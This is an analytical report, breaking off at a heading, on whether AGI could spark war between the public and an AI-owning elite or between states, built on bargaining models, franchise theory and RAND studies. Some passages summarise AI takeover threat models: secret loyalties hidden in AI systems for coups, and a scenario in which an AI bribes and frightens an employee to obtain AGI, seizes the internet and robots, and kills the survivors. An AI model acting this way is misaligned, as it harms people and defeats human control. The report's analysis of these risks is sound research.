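# Would AGI lead to war between societies and the people who control it? The argument and the role of material wealth

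## What is claimed, and how scholars explain war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. This definition follows *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few hold that it has already arrived. Some writers believe that such systems would set the wider population against the small group that owns or commands them, and that this conflict could become a war. Others reply that wars have material causes, such as scarce land, poverty and wealth worth stealing, and that these will keep producing wars with or without AI.

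This report uses "AI-enabled elite" for the small group who own or command the most capable AI: company leaders, major investors, heads of government and military commanders. Its size can only be guessed. Basu (2026), a former chief economist of the World Bank, imagines a few thousand individuals controlling AGI and warns that today's millionaires could end up in the underclass, in which case most of the rich would be outside the elite. Members of the elite may also disagree with one another. Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) gives the example of Starlink and Starshield, the satellite services of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Restrictions on these services in Ukraine slowed Ukrainian drones, and it remained unclear who had ordered the restrictions or on whose authority. Lockheed Martin has no comparable control over a fighter jet once a government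 has bought it.

### What counts as a war

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that counts deaths from organised violence, sets the most widely used thresholds for armed conflict and war. It records a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force over a stated dispute about government or territory, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. A conflict counts as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. In 2024 there were 61 active state-based conflicts, the most since records began in 1946, and eleven of them were wars, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: Sharp increase in conflicts and wars*.

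If militants fought an AI company's private guards and no state took part, UCDP would file the deaths under non-state conflict, however many there were. To count as state-based conflict, the dispute must also concern who governs, under what system, or who holds a territory. A campaign that wanted only to close data centres would fit this definition badly, but would arguably begin to count when its members demanded a change of government. The rebels must also be organised, at least enough to have announced a name, because UCDP looks for "consciously conducted and planned political campaigns rather than spontaneous violence".

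A riot is crowd violence without that organisation, so it falls outside the definition. Terrorism is violence against civilians or symbolic targets meant to frighten a wider audience, and one person can commit it. If a named group deliberately kills 25 civilians in a year, UCDP counts it as one-sided violence. An unarmed AI executive with no government post would be a civilian under its rules. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually with little fighting, and it can give that group control of a whole country with fewer than 25 deaths. UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, so an elite that took the capital would count as the state in any later fighting, and the people resisting it would count as rebels.

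### The claim

Writers who expect violence differ over who starts it, and when.

Opponents of AGI might attack while companies are still building it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, criticizes *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity willingly hands all power to virtuous superintelligent systems. Torres objects that its advocates have not thought through the transition, since virtually none of the about 8.3 billion people alive want such systems in charge. This claim is rhetorical and not based on polling. The essay presents its account of what might happen as a hypothesis and endorses only debate and persuasion. The danger does not depend on near-unanimous opposition, because even a determined minority would have a reason to act before the handover if it believed the handover was near and irreversible.

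Violence might instead come later, once AGI has taken people's income and influence. Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, argues this in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). His argument draws on the work of Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who study how states break down, and it combines two conditions. The first is popular immiseration, in which living standards stagnate or fall for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. The second is elite overproduction, in which far more people aspire to elite positions than there are positions to hold. On this account, poor and angry people seldom bring down a state alone, because they lack organisation and resources. In Heath's scenario, lawyers, analysts and programmers lose their positions to AGI, turn on the leaders who backed it, and find an audience that is already disaffected.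 The state's attempt to suppress them then sets off civil war or revolution.

Heath reports that about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered some sort of political collapse. That figure includes revolutions as well as civil wars, so it is not a probability of war. The argument also has a gap. Frustrated elites were dangerous in the past because they had money and connections inside the army and the government, and analysts who lose their jobs may not keep either.

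In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the same loss of usefulness but describe an outcome without violence. They argue that states and economies have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. Once machines take over the work, that pressure disappears and people gradually lose influence. Losing their economic value may thus give people a motive to revolt while depriving them of the means to succeed.

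The elite might also use force first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point to AI workforces loyal only to the head of an institution, secret loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to capabilities that would help them seize power. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that armies will come to depend on AI to defend themselves against other armies' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that this could give the leading supplier unprecedented power. Cotra adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability, which presumably restrains each of them while it lasts. A seizure of power by these means might kill nobody, and it would become a war only if people kept up armed resistance.

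### The material reply

The reply comes in two readings that are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

One view is that people fight wars over material things, and that these will remain scarce even with AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that knowledge, design and analysis will become very cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that there will always be scarcity in the economic sense, in which a good is scarce if its price is above zero. Physical space will probably become more valuable as the economy grows and other inputs multiply. The opposite view, which Rendall and colleagues also record, is that rapid growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.

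A positive price is weak evidence that people will turn to violence, though, since bread has a price in countries that have been at peace for generations. The economists' definition establishes that there will still be something to quarrel over, but a further argument is needed to show that anyone would use violence to get it.

On the other reading, people fight wars with material things, and intelligence alone does not supply them. Steckler (2026) once commanded a military company with roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that a swarm of AI agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. The United States has more than two million troops and some 750 bases abroad, and their equipment is mostly offline, under physical guard and in human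 hands. Even the attack drones need crews to launch them. But Steckler is arguing against a takeover by rogue AI. Unlike a rogue program, a human elite may already own factories, employ guards and give lawful orders to generals.

Both sides can be partly right. Data centres, power stations and the income from them are material wealth, so a revolt against the owners of AGI would also be a fight over wealth. Even if tanks still decide wars, AGI may change who commands them, how much a defeated side loses, or whether anyone can rely on a promise. The two sides mainly disagree about how much AGI changes the chance of war, and judging that requires an account of why wars happen.

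### Why the sides do not simply settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars recur even though they are so destructive. Both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of land, money or power the war would produce, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the parties from reaching a deal they both preferred, as well as why someone wanted to fight. Grievance, greed and fear do not explain that by themselves. Heath's remark that the wealthy have generally managed to block the taxes that would pay for relief comes closer, because it identifies an obstacle to a settlement as well as a source of anger.

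A small example shows why a deal should exist. Let the prize be worth 100. Side A would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. For A, war is worth

0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60,

and for B it is worth

0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

A will refuse any peaceful division that gives it less than 60. B will refuse any that gives it less than 20, so A can get at most 80. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than war. If A gets 70 and B gets 30, for example, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting.

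In Fearon's general version, the prize has size 1, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to each side. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. It runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> in terms of A's share, so its width is the sum of the two costs. The result assumes that each side acts as a single decision-maker, that neither is risk-seeking, and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. The first assumption fits "the public" poorly, because the public has no one to sign an agreement on its behalf.

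Suppose AGI makes the prize ten times larger, 1,000 instead of 100, while the costs of war stay at 10. A's share must then fall between 690 and 710, a range equal to 2 per cent of the prize instead of 20 per cent. Higher stakes therefore leave less room for misjudgement, but a peaceful deal is still possible. That deal does not have to be fair. If an elite has a 0.99 chance of victory and a war cost of only 1, it will accept nothing below 98 out of 100. The population, facing a cost of 10 in a war it would almost certainly lose, would rather take nothing than fight. The model predicts peace with at most 2 for the population, so dispossession without war is an ordinary outcome of bargaining between very unequal sides.

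One reason bargaining fails is private information. Suppose B knows something about its own defences that A does not, and puts A's chance of winning at 0.4. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will concede no more than 50. A still insists on 60, so no division satisfies both. B could tell A the truth, but a weak B would make the same claim to get better terms, so A has little reason to believe it. Fearon stresses this incentive to misrepresent because without it the two sides could resolve their disagreement by talking. AI may make the problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. They are discussing rival states, but a public with no intelligence service of its own would probably know even less about a company that keeps its best models in-house.

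Another obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides now but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. For unfinished AGI, the most important case is a shift in power, where the side making a promise today will soon be strong enough to break it. Fearon was writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Inside a country, courts and police ordinarily enforce agreements, which is one reason quarrels over income mostly end in legislation. They offer little protection if the elite controls them.

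The stakes may also be indivisible. Before the Franco-Prussian War, France and Prussia disagreed over who should take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because the parties can usually compromise through payments, concessions on other issues or even a lottery. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France. The parties to a dispute over AGI could likewise bargain over the pace of the work, shares in the proceeds and rights of inspection, even though whether to build it looks like a yes-or-no question. Such a bargain would not satisfy someone convinced that AGI will kill everyone, because no share of the proceeds would compensate for that.

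All of this assumes that whoever decides on war also bears its costs. Leaders often do not, and Fearon calls such cases very important in practice but sets them aside. If A's leader escapes the cost of 10, war is worth 70 to that leader, and the range of possible deals narrows to between 70 and 80. A deal is still possible because B would give something up to avoid a fight. But if the leader also expects a private gain of 25 from the war, perhaps in the form of emergency powers, war is worth 95. B will concede no more than 80, so no deal is possible. Escaping the costs is not enough to rule out a deal, because the private gain must also exceed what the fighting would cost B. An elite whose machines did its fighting would escape the costs of war, but it would not necessarily gain anything from war itself.

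In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals. Goldstein expects bargaining to fail easily because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump without warning, and because machines may have no civilians, cities or territory around which the two sides could agree to limit the fighting. The analysis covers only AI of roughly human-level power, because strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is far stronger, as when people step on ant-hills. In a conflict among humans, an elite's AI would be just as hard to measure and could improve just as suddenly, but the two sides would have more basis for agreeing on limits, since investors and generals live in cities and have families there, like the people they would be fighting.

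## War to stop AGI before it is finished

If no deal with an AI-enabled elite will hold once AGI exists, people who fear that elite have a reason to fight before AGI is finished. This would be a preventive war, which the attacker starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis forecast such a war over the building of superhuman machines. He was then directing a project in China to build an artificial brain, and he had been warning of the war on television since at least 2000.

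### The forecast, step by step

De Garis starts with Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended it until a single atom would store each bit, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld computer could then work a trillion trillion times faster than a human brain. He calls such machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. Nobody had built such a computer by 2020, but his political forecast requires only that machines visibly catch up with people and seem about to overtake them.

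Humanity then divides over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists want to build them, partly from something like religious feeling, since they would see artilects as gods and the next step in evolution. The Terrans want to prevent it, because machines far superior to people might come to see them as pests and wipe them out. The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this would end the quarrel, because everyone could take the same path, but de Garis expects that more Cyborgs would only bring the Terran attack closer, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

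The war builds up over decades. Artificial brains become the world's largest industry, and household robots get cleverer every year. As the robots approach human intelligence, a debate among engineers spreads to the public, and political parties form around the three camps. People panic, assassinate the heads of brain-building companies, and burn or sabotage robot factories. The Terrans realise they cannot wait much longer, since finished artilects would defeat them easily. They seize the world government that de Garis thinks likely by the middle of the century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. But the Cosmists expected this and have weapons of their own. They strike back at once, and the war kills billions.

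Neither camp can easily back down. The Terrans think it right to kill a few million people to save billions. The Cosmists are backed by the world's biggest industry and by the defence ministries of China and the United States, each of which is determined not to let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Ownership plays almost no part in the war De Garis describes, although he compares the dispute to the cold war division over who should own capital. Rich and poor people could be on either side, so the war would be fought over beliefs, and the owners of AI would just be the first people attacked.

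### How well the forecast holds up

De Garis takes the figure of billions from a graph of deaths in three wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths rose 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and the same growth over another 130 years gives between 2.5 and 10 billion deaths. The upper figure is more than the number of people now alive. But de Garis picked three very large wars, each deadlier than the one before, so the line through them had to rise. The graph also leaves out the decades since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At most, it helps estimate how many people a great war might kill, and it is not evidence that anyone would fight one over AI.

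De Garis bases his claim about the depth of the division on votes taken at the end of his talks. He asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe us out, and the audience usually splits between 60/40 and 40/60. But the voters chose to attend a lecture on the subject, and their opinions don't show whether they would kill for them. He says that most of them, like himself, are highly ambivalent. He concludes that an even split will make the war more bitter, but an even split among people who can see both sides seems at least as likely to produce years of argument and a messy compromise.

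The weakest step in de Garis's forecast is the assumption that people who share a belief will fight on the same side. Chinese and American generals might both be Cosmists, but de Garis says they are Cosmists because they fear each other, so it is hard to see them as allies. The Terrans would have to organise across the same borders, and the world government they are supposed to capture does not exist. The attacks on AI targets in 2026 resemble the forecast's stage of assassination and sabotage, but he doesn't explain how scattered attackers would become an army.

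Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis, makes a related objection in the profile *Hugo de Garis*. He doubts there will be another world war, and suspects that any such war would be about religion, money and national pride. He expects the quarrel between AI's supporters and detractors to be a huge part of public life, but mixed up with all the older quarrels. His view is close to the material reply, although religion and pride are not material causes, and it allows that AI could make an old conflict worse.

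*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war with different sides, between people who accept AI systems as a government and people who refuse. The paper's scenarios are written for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and it assigns them no probabilities. In this one, an AI that makes entertainment for social media obtains a copy of an AGI by bribing and frightening an employee. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept their rule, and a global war breaks out. The side with AGI wins, and the machines later kill the survivors as well.

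People in this story choose sides largely by calculation. Many want to be allied with a rising power, and the staff of the company that built the robots join because they know what the robots can do. These motives are a more believable basis for raising an army than a vote after a lecture. Those who refuse AGI's rule lose the war, which is no longer preventive because AGI already exists when the fighting begins.

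Another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios is closer to a war against an AI-enabled elite. Robotics companies come to run their own mines and factories. Their employees start to trust them more than the state for protection, and those who disagree resign. One company destroys some foreign spy drones on its premises, then attacks the drones' home base without permission. Its own government sends in the police, the company responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government uses military force. Alarmed by the precedent, companies in other countries take up arms too. The public takes sides through its political parties, but the fighting is between organisations that already have staff, money and machines.

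### Why a payment may not buy peace

The Terrans' belief that they cannot wait is worth taking seriously, even if the rest of the forecast is not, because it reflects a commitment problem. An extension of the earlier bargaining example shows when such a problem leads to war.

Suppose society and the elite divide a prize worth 100 in every period. If society fights now, it wins with probability 0.5. Once the elite has AGI, society's chance falls to 0.05. Fighting a war reduces society's payoff by 15, and the winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on.

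Take two periods, one before AGI and one after. Fighting now is worth

0.5 × 200 − 15 = 85

to society. Fighting after AGI would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 15 = −10, so society would not do it, and the elite would have no need to concede anything by then. But the elite can hand over as much as 100 today. That is better for society than 85, so a large enough payment buys peace.

Now take eleven periods, one before AGI and ten after. Fighting now is worth

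0.5 × 1,100 − 15 = 535.

A war in the next period would be worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 15 = 35 to society, so an elite with AGI will concede only about 35 in total over those ten periods. Adding all of today's 100 makes peace worth at most about 135 to society, so society fights. Yet an equal split in every period would give each side 550, which is more than society can expect from a war, and more than the elite can expect if a war costs it the same. The elite might sincerely offer that split, but it would have no reason to honour the offer once it had AGI, and society knows this in advance.

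The speed at which society loses power matters as much as the size of the loss. If society's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as before, but in ten equal steps of 0.045, a war fought one period from now is worth 0.455 × 1,000 − 15 = 440 to society. The elite has to concede at least that much later to prevent it. Peace can therefore bring society 100 + 440 = 540, compared with 535 from fighting now. The difference is small but grows each period, so the elite can keep making concessions that prevent war until society has almost no power left. This is roughly the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

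The example makes the strong assumptions that the winner keeps everything for good and that no promise about later periods is binding. Courts that the elite did not control, or a foreign guarantor, could make such a promise credible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments.

The example also assumes that wealth is the same with and without AGI. Suppose instead that wealth is only 20 a period without AGI, so the elite can hand over 20 today, and society gets 20 a period if it wins and stops AGI. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 220 − 15 = 95 to society, and peace is worth at most 20 + 35 = 55. The deal still fails, but the best offer falls short by 40 instead of 400. Material wealth therefore matters even in a war fought out of fear, because people who destroy AGI give up whatever it would have produced.

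Finally, society has to expect the fall from 0.5 to 0.05. People who think AGI is hype don't expect that fall, so they have no reason to go to war before AGI is finished.

### The same logic between states

Governments fit this model better than the public does, since each has a single leadership, an army and an intelligence service. In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris asked what Russia or China would do if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Harris suggested that even rumours of such a breakthrough could make our species go berserk. A government might act on a rumour because, by the time it had proof, it could be too late to stop the deployment.

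Some opponents of AGI regard deploying it as an act of aggression in itself. An AGI that obeys its owner could impose the owner's values on everyone else, so making AI obedient would not reassure the owner's rivals and might well alarm them more. An obvious objection is that industrialisation posed much the same threat. Other companies would also sell AI that does what its customers want, and an AGI would need robots or weapons before it could coerce anyone. Calling deployment aggression makes most sense if one owner gets so far ahead, so quickly, that nobody else's AI can counter theirs.

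Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race between the United States and China could lead to war. Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. A government might also enter a confrontation unaware that secret cyberattacks had already crippled its forces. They see reasons to doubt that a government would deliberately start a preventive war. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The two countries might fight over it even without an AI race.

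*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is the most systematic treatment of this risk. Its variables, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, are the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The worked example includes the shift (from 0.5 to 0.05) and the cost (15), but it assumes that a successful war stops the shift for good and that a stronger rival will take everything it can. Both assumptions make war look more attractive than it may be.

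On this account, the danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. The ten-step version of the example has the same implication. Clark therefore concludes that the risk depends partly on how many leaders come to believe in powerful AI, so informing them about it could make war more likely.

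Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a country is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a country with a working AGI already knows whether the technology matters and may have better means of attack. If the same pattern held within a country, an elite with a finished AGI would be more likely to attack whoever was about to build another than the public would be to attack the elite before it finished.

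### What holds states back

One restraint on such a war is that nobody can be sure who is ahead, or by how much. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that such threats are credible. There is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would look like the last chance to act. According to most reports, Chinese experts don't see such a moment approaching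 either.

That judgement about pace could be wrong, which matters because, in the worked example, the same loss of power can lead to peace if it comes in ten steps and to war if it comes in one.

The gains from AGI are also in doubt, at least against a country with nuclear weapons. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the effects of the nuclear revolution. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead more or less at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together the first time, and the attacker could not test them realistically beforehand.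 The defender can add decoys, and if missile defences became perfect it could smuggle bombs in by other routes. In the example, a nuclear state that falls behind in AI does not see its prospects drop to 0.05, because it can still destroy some of the winner's cities.

Fearon has little to offer a non-nuclear country, and nothing in the argument protects a population from its own government.

Fear of retaliation should also discourage an attack, though Katzke and Futerman are less confident of this in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). A government might think it could remove a rival's lead by destroying enough of the rival's AI infrastructure with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and that both sides would then stop short of a nuclear exchange. They think these milder options may make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

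Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also sees a gap in deterrence. Sabotage, a cyberattack or the assassination of a researcher may be hard to trace, and it is difficult to deter someone who expects to escape detection. But an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much. Mueller adds that, rather than attack, China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use.

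All these restraints depend on leaders' beliefs, which can be mistaken. Mueller's chapter cites Japan, whose government began a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative seemed worse. Protection that doesn't depend on what the other side believes would be safer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less.

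Preventive war is only one of the ways in which AI might lead to fighting. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues consider six in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which RAND has summarised:

- A shift in the balance of power persuades leaders that they have a new opportunity for aggression.
- Leaders attack to prevent a rival from gaining a large advantage.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so that aggression looks cheaper.
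- AI causes economic and social upheaval at home, and leaders deflect the anger by attacking another country.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

RAND judges all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards reduce the risk further.

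That verdict is better supported for some of the six than for others. By Fearon's argument, nuclear weapons reduce both the opportunity for conquest and the motive for preventive war, as long as the intended victim has them. He also guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. History is somewhat reassuring about unintended action, since Mueller finds strong evidence that wars do not start by accident, but it includes no autonomous weapons on the scale now in prospect. Replacing soldiers with machines is more worrying, because a leader who chooses war would then suffer even less from it, which narrows the bargaining range. Oversight protects against hawkish advice only while the people in charge are willing to overrule that advice.

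Domestic upheaval is the pathway to war most directly relevant to a conflict between society and the elite. Anger at the owners of AI could lead to a war against foreigners, with the public and the elite on the same side.

### Could a population fight a preventive war?

It is harder for a population to start a preventive war than for a president and a few generals, because each person has to decide whether to join, and everyone who joins risks death or prison for a benefit that would also go to those who stayed at home. People who follow the subject in the news also have little chance of agreeing on when to strike if intelligence agencies can't tell when a rival's AI is about to become decisive.

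De Garis avoids this problem by having the Terrans seize a government before they start killing. He is probably right to do so, because a state has powers that a crowd lacks. But opponents of AGI who controlled a state would seldom need a war against its companies, since they could cut off the electricity, withdraw permits and send officials to remove the chips. Serious fighting would begin only if a company could resist, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the robot makers, or if the state split and part of the army backed the owners of AI. Either way, the population would be fighting through an institution that already had weapons and a chain of command.

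Other countries are also building AGI, which makes a preventive revolt less worthwhile. Suppose society wins at home, but a foreign laboratory finishes AGI two periods later and ends the gains from victory. In the eleven-period example, winning is then worth only 200 instead of 1,100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 200 − 15 = 85, so the elite's offer of 100 today is enough to prevent it. A preventive revolt makes sense only if it stops AGI everywhere or has allies abroad. The chance of winning matters as much. If society had only a one-in-ten chance, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 1,100 − 15 = 95 even if victory were permanent, and the same offer of 100 would prevent war.

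Small groups face fewer of these obstacles. They do not need public agreement, and Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that some attacks on AI targets would require very little from the attacker. A handful of people can burn a building or kill an executive, though they could hardly halt an industry spread over several countries. In the same volume, Fearon's main fear about AGI is that it would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which would let them kill far more people without an army. A settlement with the public could not reliably stop such groups, because even if the elite paid the full 100 and most people accepted it, nobody could order the remaining few to put down their weapons.

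## What happens to the bargain between rich and poor when labour loses its value

Still, few people would join a war if a settlement gave most people more than they could hope to win by fighting. Rich minorities have made such settlements before. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) provides the best-known theory of why they did so. It examines why the propertied men who ran nineteenth-century Britain gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them.

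### Why elites gave away the vote

They argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Britain had been through the Luddite riots, the Peterloo Massacre and the Swing riots by the time Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831. Grey told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The resulting act let 813,000 people vote and left out about 23 million. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and again in 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and income inequality, which had been rising, fell.

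An elite that fears revolution could hand out money instead of giving poor people the vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows when that fails. The poor majority can seize the economy in any period, but doing so destroys part of it, and the damage is only occasionally small enough to make revolt worthwhile. The elite hands out money at those moments and stops when the danger passes, as everyone knows it will. If such moments are rare, no payment made during one of them is enough to prevent a revolt, so the elite gives poor people the vote, which lets them keep voting for redistribution after the danger has passed. If the moments are frequent, money is enough, because the elite will soon have to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without first becoming a full democracy.

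They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, cites work by Aidt and Jensen on Europe between 1820 and 1938 as empirical support for the theory. The evidence that votes bring equality is weaker. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, find that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after tax, and that inequality tends to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people own most of the land. Democracies also differ widely in how much they redistribute. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has all the income, Ova puts the United States, Britain and Finland within 0.01 of one another before taxes and transfers in 2019, but at 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 after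 them.

The theory also assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this history but argue that people become harder to exclude once they have formed political parties. AGI might weaken this argument by making it easier to exclude them.

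### Three cases

The revolution constraint is the least a ruling group must concede to keep the population from revolting. In a simplified form,

*T* = *p*(1 − *m*)*Y* − *w*,

where *T* is the least transfer that prevents a revolt, *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *m* is the share of output it destroys, *Y* is total output and *w* is total wages. A successful revolt wins everything that survives, a failed one wins nothing, and people who revolt give up their wages. If *T* is negative, people do better by working than by revolting, and the elite need not pay them anything. The numbers below are an illustration and not an estimate of anything.

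| Case | *p* | *m* | *Y* | *w* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before AGI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| 2. AGI, and a revolt could still succeed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 10 | 110 |
| 3. AGI, and a revolt is almost hopeless | 0.02 | 0.2 | 300 | 10 | −5.2 |

Before AGI, a revolt is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 to people who earn 60, so they stay at work.

AGI then triples output and cuts wages to 10. A revolt is now worth 120 to the people, so the elite has to add 110 to their wages to prevent one. The fall in wages accounts for 50 of the rise in *T*, and the growth in output for the other 80. Abundance alone therefore does not reduce the transfer needed to keep the peace, because it also gives people more to seize. The owners can afford the 110. Their income is 290, and they could expect only 0.5 × 0.8 × 300 = 120 from fighting a revolt, so they would give up as much as 170 to avoid one.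 Any transfer between 110 and 170 leaves both sides better off than a revolt would. This range spans 60 because a revolt would destroy 60 of output.

In the last case *p* has fallen to 0.02, mainly because machines have replaced soldiers and police. A revolt is worth 4.8, which is less than wages alone, at 10, so the elite doesn't have to give people anything to prevent one. People live on a sixth of what they used to earn, yet have no material reason to fight. With these figures, a revolt is worth less than wages once its chance of success drops below about 4 per cent.

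The danger of war is greatest in the middle case, where peace depends on whether people believe the owners' promise. The owners would promise at most 170. If people think the owners will keep their promise with probability *h*, they value it at 170*h*, which reaches 110 only if *h* is at least 0.65. If trust is lower, no promise the owners would be willing to keep can prevent a revolt. People who expect the third case to follow have good reason for distrust. If they expect *p* to collapse next year and stay low, even a very large payment this year may not be enough, as in the earlier eleven-period example.

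The middle case might never arrive. If *p* fell to 0.02 while wages were still 60, people would lose the power to revolt before they had a motive. If software replaced office workers long before robots replaced police, people would have a motive while they still had the power, and that interval would be dangerous. The size of the boom also matters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a 2026 White House report that gives estimates of AI's effect on world output ranging from 1 to 45 per cent. With output at 145, *T* is 48 if wages are 10 and −2 if wages are still 60.

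The formula exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it treats the population as a single actor that can decide to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same simplification, arguing that a revolution can deny a share of the spoils to people who don't take part. Ova is more doubtful, because people in a crowd can see that others share their anger, whereas people reading personalised feeds may share a grievance without knowing it. Ova also calculates, from research on how quickly people get used to changes in their lives, that a sharp fall in living standards makes revolt attractive for only about four to nine years.

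The formula may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out anything an elite might pay voluntarily. Raising people's income from 10 back to 60 would cost the owners 50 out of 290. If output grew to 3,000, it would cost them less than 2 per cent of their income, so even a mildly generous elite might pay it. But people would then depend on that generosity continuing.

### Why AGI might lead there

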